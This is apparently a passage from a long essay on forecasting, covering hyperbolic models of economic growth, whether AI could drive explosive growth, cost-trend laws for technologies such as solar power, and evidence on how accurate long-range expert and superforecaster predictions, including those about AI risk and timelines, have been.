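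Kremer partly answers the concern about errors in the population estimates. Random errors would tend to hide the positive relationship he found between population and growth, because underestimating population in one period makes growth over the following period look too fast. A shared bias toward smooth acceleration would be more serious, but McEvedy and Jones seem to have pictured population jumping after major inventions and then leveling off. Kremer's result also holds for the 27 observations after 200 BC, when Roman and Chinese censuses provide some evidence.

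Kremer also found support for his model in societies that had no contact with each other for thousands of years. Those that started with more people had faster technological progress and population growth. This evidence doesn't depend on the shape of the world population curve.

Even though the ancient data are weak, there is still a case that growth sped up over the very long run. But the weak data make it hard to tell whether growth followed a smooth hyperbola or a few periods of exponential growth, and only the hyperbola implies a date at which output would become infinite.

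### Whether AI could restore the feedback

A commenter in an online discussion of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* argues that models of early growth normally stop working eventually, and that this one stopped when people no longer turned economic progress into more children. But AI might substitute for population growth. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that it could turn money into researchers. Output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and so more output, regardless of birth rates.

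Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, examined this possibility in a 2021 report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* He defined explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30 percent a year. Roodman's model gives an even chance that this will happen by 2043. Davidson concluded that economic theory and the historical record do not rule out explosive growth this century, but do not justify confidence that it will happen.

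His argument depends on whether society can accumulate labor as it accumulates machines. In a standard model, doubling both machines and workers doubles output. If about a third of national income goes to the owners of machines, doubling machines alone raises output by only about 26 percent. Each further round of investment adds less, so growth fades unless technology keeps improving. If AI and robots could do all the work, however, doubling them would double output. Better technology would then raise the growth rate, because each machine would produce more new machines.

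Roodman notes that Robert Solow's standard growth model settles at a steady rate because Solow assumed that technology and the workforce grow at rates set outside the model. If the economy can invest in both, steady growth almost never occurs, and the model either explodes or decays. Roodman argues that economists have no equally simple explanation for why US income per head has grown by a fairly steady 1.7 percent a year since 1820.

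One objection is that new ideas are getting harder to find. In a fully automated economy, this delays the explosion but does not prevent it. Suppose technology improves by only 26 percent each time the number of machines doubles. Each machine then produces 26 percent more, so if society invests the same share of output, the number of machines grows 26 percent faster after each doubling, and growth still accelerates, though more slowly.

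Tasks that AI cannot do are a more serious problem. Suppose people must still do a tenth of the work, and every product needs all kinds of work in fixed proportions. Even if machines did the other nine-tenths instantly and for free, moving everyone to the remaining tenth would raise output only tenfold. Over 30 years, that is growth of about 8 percent a year, and growth would then stop. Growth of 30 percent a year for 30 years would multiply output by about 2,600, so people's share of the work would have to fall below one part in 2,600.

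The assumption of fixed proportions is too strict, since buyers can switch to things that machines make cheaply. AI developers and robot makers could also keep automating the remaining tasks. But growth in the richest countries has stayed roughly steady through two centuries of automation in farming and manufacturing, which suggests that automating a large part of the economy is not enough to make growth accelerate. Davidson's argument requires AI to replace nearly all labor, including research and physical work, and nobody has observed an economy where that happened.

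Other limits are physical. Factories and power stations take time to build, and experiments take time to run. Roodman notes that such delays prevent infinite output but still allow it to become very large. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up to his model, output exploded and then collapsed.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Most published estimates of AI's effect on growth are far below Davidson's threshold. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), estimated that AI would profitably take over or assist with about 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years and cut the cost of those tasks by about 14 percent on average. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected in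 September 2025 that AI would raise US output by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth.

Anthropic, an AI company, published a much higher figure in November 2025. It used its Claude model to estimate how much time AI had saved in 100,000 conversations and concluded that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for a decade. The estimate assumes that the whole economy adopts them within ten years, and it leaves out the time people spend checking the AI's work.

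The measured effects of generative AI are small and uncertain. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated in November 2025 that it had raised US labor productivity by at most 1.3 percent since ChatGPT appeared three years earlier. They based this estimate on the time workers said they had saved. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3 percent of their time, but the records showed no significant effect on hours or earnings.

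These figures are weak evidence for or against explosive growth. Most are estimates of how much existing tools speed up existing work, and they leave out the possibility that AI will do most research and build its own replacements. An accelerating economy would also look ordinary for a long time. With Roodman's value for B, growth that starts at 3 percent a year would reach only 3.6 percent after ten years and 4.5 percent after 20, but 17 percent after 50. Recessions and booms can easily hide a rise of 0.6 percentage points over a decade.

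## Forecasts of technology, from cost trends to dated inventions

The case for putting AI first also depends on forecasts of technology, including when powerful AI will arrive. Some forecasters extend a measured trend, such as the falling price of solar panels. Others predict when a particular invention will arrive. Researchers have checked both kinds of forecast against later events, and those based on trends have been more accurate.

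### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law began with Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a computer chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Researchers now use the name for the broader idea that a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year.

Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft costs by Theodore Wright, is the formula for an experience curve. It ties cost to cumulative production, the number of units ever made:

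**cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^(−w)**

Under this formula, each doubling of the total cuts the cost by the same share. If w is 0.32, a doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.32), or 0.80, so the cost falls by 20 percent.

Moore's law and Wright's law give identical forecasts while cumulative production grows at a steady rate. If cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts costs by 20 percent, costs fall by a little over 10 percent a year. If production then slows so that the next doubling takes ten years, costs fall by only about 2 percent a year under Wright's law but still by a little over 10 percent under Moore's.

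Under Moore's law, costs fall at the same speed whatever anyone does, whereas under Wright's law, policies that increase production now make the technology cheaper sooner. The two laws are hard to tell apart using past data, because production of most technologies has grown at a fairly steady percentage rate.

### Replaying old forecasts

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six cost formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They used hindcasting, which means forecasting from past dates with only the data available then, as Lunsford and West did for economic growth.

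Wright's law produced the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

Doubling the forecast horizon more than doubled the errors. Nagy and colleagues illustrated this with the cost of electricity from home solar panels, using data up to 2009. They forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two in either direction, and 2 cents for 2030, with a typical error of about a factor of five.

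Farmer and Lafond began with cost data for 66 technologies and kept the 53 with a statistically clear fall in cost. They based each forecast on only the latest five yearly changes, which let them make 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to 20 years.

The next table applies their error formula to three technologies from their data, assuming 33 years of past prices for each. A typical miss of 2 means the actual cost could easily be half or double the forecast.

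| Horizon (years) | Danish wind turbines | Solar modules | Transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 6.3 |

Costs that fall faster also tend to fall less smoothly, which is why the errors for transistors are the largest. The forecast for transistors is still very informative, because an error of a factor of six matters little when the total change is so large. Their cost fell by about 40 percent a year, which over 20 years would make them roughly 22,000 times cheaper. Wind turbines would become only about 2.2 times cheaper over the same period, and an error of a factor of 1.5 is a large part of that.

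At horizons beyond 11 years, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast. Wright's law hardly corrects this error. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, forecasts from Wright's law and Moore's law usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them adds little confidence.

### Solar power beat the models

Solar power is the best-known case of forecasters underestimating progress. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how quickly the cost of building solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections, from nine teams that model the energy system for climate policy, averaged 2.6 percent a year, and all were below 6 percent.

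Costs actually fell 15 percent a year. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate, but it cost about $20.

The modelers did not present these figures as forecasts, but many had built limits into their models on how fast companies could install solar panels and how low costs could go. Actual costs fell below several of these minimums. Way and colleagues argue that such limits always make solar power look more expensive and less widely used.

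Experts may also have been reluctant to forecast large falls in cost. The climate researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" for predicting an 80 percent drop in ten years. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend methods, describes a 2021 comparison of expert judgments and statistical models for six energy technologies. Both tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred, so experts' caution cannot fully explain the underestimates.

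Way and colleagues also tested forecasts based on Wright's law against past data. For solar power, wind power and batteries, most later costs fell inside the forecasts' 95 percent intervals. But the test favored the method, because Wright's law requires a figure for future production and the test used the amounts companies actually went on to build. A forecaster at the time would have had to guess them.

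The cost of solar electricity has leveled off since 2022. It rose 0.6 percent in 2024, according to *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025) by the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). The average for 2025 was unchanged at $44 per megawatt-hour, or 4.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to IRENA's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*. Equipment kept getting cheaper, but higher financing costs and slightly lower output per unit of capacity canceled out the savings. The cost of installing solar power has fallen 88 percent since 2010, according to Kizhakedath's *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (2026).

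These figures allow a rough check on the 2013 forecast by Nagy and colleagues. Interpolating between their forecasts for 2020 and 2030 gives about 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for home systems in 2025. They put large plants at two-thirds of that cost, or about 2.3 cents. The actual 4.4 cents is nearly twice that, and inflation explains part of the gap. This error after 16 years is well within the range they gave.

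Solar installations have continued to grow quickly. The world added a record 664 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025 (Casey, 2026, *World adds 664GW of solar PV in 2025*), though IRENA counts just over 500. Solar panels generated 2,106 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 7 percent of the world total and 30 percent more than the year before (Casey, 2026, *Renewables account for 31.7% of global electricity generation*).

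Even this growth fell well short of the trend. Farmer and Lafond noted in 2015 that solar would supply 20 percent of the world's energy in 2027 if it kept growing by 42.5 percent a year. On that path, its share would have been about 8 percent in 2024. The actual share was about 3 percent, since only around 40 percent of the world's energy goes to generating electricity.

At the time, the International Energy Agency's most favorable scenario for renewables had solar panels supplying 16 percent of the world's *electricity* in 2050. If solar generation keeps growing by 30 percent a year, it will pass that level before 2030. Extending the trend overshot by nearly a factor of three within a decade, while the agency's scenario may have put the 16 percent mark more than 20 years too late.

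### Nuclear power fell short

By contrast, Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades, forecasts of nuclear power's cost in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three. The cost of electricity from new American reactors generally rose as companies built more of them, so Wright's law would have wrongly predicted a decline.

World output from nuclear plants grew rapidly in the 1970s and then leveled off. A forecaster who extended the trend from 1980 would have expected far more nuclear power than exists today. Opening dates for individual plants have also slipped. In 2015, the British reactors at Hinkley Point were due to open in 2023, but they are still under construction.

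Way and colleagues point out that solar power, wind power and batteries have recently grown about as fast as nuclear power did in the 1970s. A forecaster could not have predicted from growth rates alone which technologies would keep expanding. Costs would have been a better guide, because they were falling for solar, wind and batteries but not for nuclear power.

### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

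In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, the most famous attempt of its time to forecast inventions. Kahn had co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organization that had worked on the subject for five years. The book lists 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered "very likely" before the end of the century.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that came true to "What were they thinking?" About 45 percent of the forecasts had an average rating in the top two categories, which counted as accurate. The lower categories included "not yet", for inventions that might still appear after 2000.

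About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with less than half in other fields. The judges gave their highest ratings to forecasts such as widespread business use of computers and television broadcasts direct from satellites to homes. They gave some of their lowest ratings to human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

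Albright suggested that the difference arose because computing and communications, unlike hibernation, already had long-running trends of rising capability and falling cost in 1967. Kahn and Wiener could extend those trends and ask what people would do with cheap computers.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, examined how confident Kahn and Wiener had been in their forecasts. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their main list of 100 innovations. They gave another 25 "less likely" innovations odds of between 5 to 1 against and 5 to 1 in favor. The upper end of that range is a probability of 83 percent, so each innovation on the main list should have had a higher probability than that. If so, they were right about half as often as they expected.

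Muehlhauser finds that the hundreds of statements in Kahn and Wiener's book read most naturally as predictions, although the two men wrote in it that they were not trying to predict the future.

### Military forecasts for 2020

A later study found much better results for forecasts of military technology. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, gathered 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, giving partial credit to forecasts that were partly right.

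The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about gathering, processing or disrupting information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Sensors scored highest, at 0.95, and weapons aimed at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50. Albright had found the same split between information technology and everything else.

Kott and Perconti also describe two other studies of long-range forecasts. In one, forecasters in 1981 predicted which of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen by 2011. They were right about 13, and someone tossing a coin would do that well about one time in 20. The other study, by Fye and colleagues in 2013, covered many technology forecasts and found much lower accuracy.

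| Forecasts | Horizon | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | 33 years | Judges rated it good and on time | 45% |
| Military technologies | 20 to 30 years | A tested system existed somewhere | 76% (average score) |
| Mental health care | 30 years | The development happened or not, as forecast | 72% |
| Fye and colleagues, short and medium term | 1 to 10 years | It happened close to the stated date | 38–39% |
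| Fye and colleagues, long term | 11 years or more | It happened close to the stated date | 14% |

Much of the gap between 76 and 14 percent probably comes from the scoring rules. Fye and colleagues accepted an error of 30 percent of the horizon, so an invention forecast for 20 years ahead had to arrive between years 14 and 26. Kott and Perconti accepted any date up to 2020 and counted a forecast as correct if a single system had passed its tests, even if no army had bought it. The military forecasts are good evidence that informed people can tell which technologies will be possible within a generation, but much weaker evidence that they can tell when a technology will arrive or how widely it will be used.

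### Three science-fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted a test closer to forecasts of advanced AI. He worked with Arb Research, a small research company, which scored nonfiction predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky explains in *The track record of futurists seems fine* that the three writers suited the test because they had made predictions somewhat like those about AI, had probably thought about them carefully, and did not owe their fame to having been right.

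Leech (2022) concluded in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either." Karnofsky found this mildly encouraging, because the record did not show that long-range forecasting is hopeless, and he thought today's AI forecasters take more care, for instance by stating probabilities and practicing how to judge them.

Critics disputed many of the individual verdicts, which often depended on what a loosely worded sentence meant. The programmer Dan Luu, who had scored futurists himself, was among those who challenged the favorable reading. Others asked whether greater care helps much with an event as unusual as the arrival of powerful AI, or whether professional forecasters stay too close to respectable opinion. A counterargument is that writing to entertain distracted the novelists more.

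The disagreement about wording limits how much anyone can conclude from the scores. The test supports the modest claim that thoughtful amateurs get a fair number of predictions right over several decades. It can't show whether their probabilities would have been reliable, because they rarely gave any.

### Why dates are harder than costs

The cost of a solar panel reflects thousands of small improvements in materials, factories and transport. If one fails, others can make up for it, so the total is steadier than any of its parts. Way and colleagues note that costs can be predictable even when the particular innovations behind them are not.

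A specific invention has less room for substitution. Suppose a device needs five advances, each with an 80 percent chance of arriving on time. If the advances are independent, the chance that all five do is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. A forecaster who finds each advance likely may still be wrong about the device.

Even an accurate cost trend gives an imprecise date. Farmer and Lafond consider a rival technology that costs a third as much as solar modules did in 2013 and never gets cheaper. If solar costs fall by about 10 percent a year, they reach the rival's level in about 2024. But by their formula, the chance that solar is cheaper is only about 17 percent in 2019 and reaches 84 percent in 2037. A forecaster with a well-tested trend would therefore need an 18-year range to have a two-thirds chance of including the date.

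Forecasting a technology's social effects also requires predicting what people will want and what governments will allow. Kahn and Wiener's list included automated grocery stores, which were technically possible by 2000, but few shoppers wanted them. Kott and Perconti recommend scoring forecasts on whether a technology is ready, not on how many people have adopted it, partly because adoption also depends on markets and competitors. This makes forecasts easier to judge, but it leaves out the effects that usually make a technology important.

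### Hindsight and missing failures

Judges who know the outcome can read a vague forecast generously. Albright's panel disagreed most about ambiguous items, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit. Kott and Perconti removed forecasts that were too vague to judge, but their experts still had to decide what an author in the 1990s had meant. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasts' caveats, changing "it is possible that" to "it will", which could make a careful forecaster look worse.

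Muehlhauser's main complaint about the Kahn and Wiener scoring is that it has no baseline, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they considered each innovation. Without one, a forecaster can score well by predicting what everybody already expects. The military set also includes two opposite forecasts, one that an aircraft would carry an electromagnetic gun and another that no aircraft or ground vehicle would have one.

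Most studies that score forecasts also ignore important technologies that the forecasters failed to mention. Kott and Perconti consider this a profound limitation of their own study, because failing to foresee an enemy's new weapon can be as harmful as expecting one that never comes. For inventions that could cause a global catastrophe, omissions may matter more than incorrect predictions.

The cost studies have a similar gap. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of price and production figures, so a product that failed after three years could not qualify. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that had not clearly become cheaper, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and refined sugar. They made this choice using each technology's complete record, but a forecaster partway through that record would not have known which trends would last.

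When they repeated the analysis on random halves of the 53 remaining technologies, the errors grew in the same way. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a small group of products, but it doesn't test whether the result holds for the products they left out. Way and colleagues estimate that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. The good record of cost trends therefore applies to technologies that have already been getting cheaper for some time.

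### How far ahead anyone has tested

Most of the scored forecasts of inventions were made about 30 years ahead. Asimov made his predictions for 2014 in 1964, 50 years ahead, and newspapers praised them when that year came, but they are guesses by one man about a single year.

Of the 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's cost data, only American milk production has a record longer than 40 years. Every test at a horizon beyond 34 years, up to the longest at 73, therefore uses the cost of milk, which fell steadily by about 2 percent a year.

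For solar modules, with 33 years of data, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a typical error of a factor of about 60 in either direction for a forecast a century ahead. This assumes that the trend never breaks, which is doubtful over a century. They cite research on computing in which progress sped up over the long run, and they suggest that a constant rate may be a fair approximation only for periods of 50 years or less.

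Moore's original trend changed much sooner. According to *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, the number of components on a chip doubled every year at first and every two years later. Over a decade, the first rate produces a 1,024-fold increase and the second a 32-fold increase.

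## Expert probabilities over decades, including those for AI

Forecasts of costs and population extend measured trends, but there is no measured trend for human extinction. Ord puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at one in ten, while Greaves and MacAskill assume one in a thousand. Both figures rely on judgment, and there is little evidence on how accurate such judgments are over decades.

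### Why most old forecasts are impossible to score

In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser, who also examined Kahn and Wiener's list of inventions, found it hard to learn much from forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead.

Vague wording is one reason old forecasts are hard to check. A 1964 forecast was that "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" would exist by 2000, but it didn't specify what such a machine would do. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, and the actual level was about 370. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check, though. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would pass a million people by 2000, but the sources that counted cities gave figures for other years.

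Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. Someone who is right half the time has done well if they claimed 50 percent confidence and badly if they claimed 90 percent. Words such as "likely" don't help, because people use them to mean very different probabilities.

Like Kahn and Wiener's list, most of the forecasts had no baseline to show how hard they were to get right. Few forecasters had much reason to aim for accuracy, since hardly anyone planned to check the results.

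Muehlhauser thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work came closest to avoiding these problems. Tetlock had collected thousands of probabilities from political experts since the 1980s, and people often cite him as showing that experts do no better than chance beyond five years. Muehlhauser found that the experts' accuracy had fallen toward chance by five years, but by less than he had assumed.

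### A 25-year test

Some of Tetlock's questions looked 25 years ahead, and the last of those resolved in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to estimate the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Some participants specialized in the subject, and the others were well-educated people from related fields.

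The Brier score measures the accuracy of a probability as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

Tetlock and colleagues also scored a hypothetical forecaster who gave every question the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so this forecaster is a demanding benchmark.

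| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, benchmark | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, benchmark | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Expertise helped in forecasting which countries would become declared nuclear powers within 25 years. On average, specialists gave a probability of 72 percent to countries that did and 9 percent to those that did not, while non-specialists gave 52 and 13 percent.

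Specialists also raised fewer false alarms. When they gave a country more than a 50 percent chance, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the others. Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the danger they study, as people often suspect AI researchers of doing, but that expectation was wrong in this case.

Expertise made no difference to forecasts of border changes. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that scientists understand what it takes to build a nuclear bomb much better than anyone understands what makes a region secede. If so, how much expertise helps in forecasting AI depends on which of these problems AI resembles more. Building a powerful system is partly an engineering problem, but whether it leads to catastrophe also depends on how companies and governments behave.

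Errors grew with the horizon, about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. They grew partly because more events happen in 25 years than in five, which also increases the benchmark's errors. The border forecasts had about a third less error than the benchmark at five and ten years, but only about 12 percent less at 25. The nuclear specialists still had half the benchmark's error at 25 years.

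This is encouraging, but only three countries changed their nuclear status: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the period as placid.

They extended the error curves to 100 years and found that the nuclear specialists would still do better than someone who always answers 50 percent. That is a weak test for rare events, since always answering "no" also beats always answering 50 percent whenever fewer than a quarter of them happen.

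### The nuclear war that did not happen

In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Average probability of nuclear use within | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Others | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon between the forecasts and 2022, so the specialists scored better than the others. Tetlock and colleagues also calculated scores for an imaginary history in which nuclear war broke out between 1997 and 2007. In that history the specialists would have done worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73. Until a catastrophe happens, whoever gave it the lowest probability scores best, so the real scores cannot show whether the risk was small or the world was lucky.

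The answers for longer periods also depend on how people add up risk. If the chance of an event is f in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is:

**1 − (1 − f)^T**

A constant risk of 1 percent a year compounds to 63 percent over a century. A risk of 5 percent a decade compounds to 40 percent, the same as the specialists' average, but 13 percent a decade compounds to 75 percent, far more than the 42 percent the others gave. Most participants raised their estimates too little as the period lengthened, so a person's estimate for a century may depend on whether they consider it decade by decade or all at once.

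The answer scale was also a problem. It moved in steps of ten percentage points, and 65 percent of answers were zero. Respondents could not use it to distinguish a risk of 0.4 percent from one of 3 percent, a gap about the size of the main disagreement over AI.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest collection of such probabilities comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on questions that resolve within about two years. The other 89 were experts, mostly specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. The questions ranged from test scores of AI systems in 2024 to human extinction by 2100.

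The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The table gives the median answers.

| Probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

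In the rows for AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that subject. Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI, measured in percentage points. The AI specialists' median probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', but even the superforecasters' median is nearly four times the 0.1 percent that Greaves and MacAskill assume for an AI-driven catastrophe.

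Superforecasters considered AI the most likely cause of extinction, but they gave nuclear war a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, almost twice the chance they gave AI. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, both groups still favored AI for additional spending.

### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. Participants worked in teams, explained their reasoning, and could earn money by persuading others. Few changed their minds, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side substantially changed the other's views.

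A few participants blamed the format, citing slow feedback, hasty notes and discussion threads that never became conversations. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people whose views were further apart. The worried group, all specialists, gave a median probability of 20 percent for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the skeptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. The institute asked them to find the questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the participants expected one of the best questions to close the gap by only about one percentage point out of 20.

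The two groups' estimates were much closer for a longer period and a broader set of harms. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, that AI would cause a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon AI could do great harm.

The tournament's numbers are hard to interpret. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members worry about AI. People who find the arguments for AI risk convincing are also more likely to specialize in it, so the experts' higher estimates may partly reflect who chose the field.

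Participants' general outlook may affect their estimates too. Those who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, although these risks have little in common.

The form of the question can matter even more. In a separate survey, members of the public who gave odds, such as 1 in 10,000, estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower than those who gave percentages. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who understand probability better and in many cases had already formed a view. But the institute had not tested this on them, and even a tiny fraction of that effect could matter, because the AI specialists' median for extinction was only about eight times the superforecasters'.

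Good forecasters do not always give low estimates of AI risk. Samotsvety, a small group of very successful forecasters, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, assuming no other catastrophe came first. Its question differs from the tournament's, but hardly by enough to explain a tenfold difference in the estimates.

### How the tournament's early forecasts turned out

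The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that the institute could score by 2025. Four of these were about AI. Three covered standard tests in mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and the fourth asked when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

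| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred. In 2022, the median superforecaster expected the Olympiad result in 2035, but it came in 2025.

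The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent evidence, those ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. But all four came from the same improvement in language models, so the true ratio is closer to what a single question would give, perhaps three or four to one.

Climate technology, by contrast, progressed more slowly than forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tons that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both AI and climate technology, experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about progress in their own field, but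 their forecasts were more accurate only for AI.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule.

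### Forecasts of when AI will arrive

People who forecast when powerful AI will arrive often do so more than once. Few of the predicted dates have passed, but the size and direction of the revisions show how reliable the earlier forecasts were.

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, asking when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, the combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2061. That date moved only one year earlier, to 2060, in the 2022 survey. It then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents and was the first after the release of ChatGPT.

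The 2016 group also expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, but chatbots were doing so about three years earlier. Most of the researchers evidently did not foresee how quickly language models would improve, though their forecasts don't show which assumption failed because they gave only dates.

Their answers also depended on the wording. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation. The date for an even chance was 2116, compared with 2047 for every task, even though an occupation is a collection of tasks. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of control was 5 percent. Researchers who were asked more narrowly about extinction because people could not control AI gave a median of 10 percent, although the narrower event cannot be more likely.

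Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy built a more explicit forecast in 2020, usually called the "biological anchors" report. It estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra used the human brain, and the evolution that produced it, to estimate how much computation the training would need. Such a system becomes affordable when:

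**spending × computation per dollar × gains from better algorithms = computation needed**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the training needs a billion times more computation than today's largest project. The system is 27 years away if the left side grows tenfold every three years, and 36 years away if it grows tenfold every four. An error of a factor of 1,000 in the requirement moves the date by 9 to 12 years. The forecast therefore depends on an uncertain estimate of the requirement and on three trends continuing for decades.

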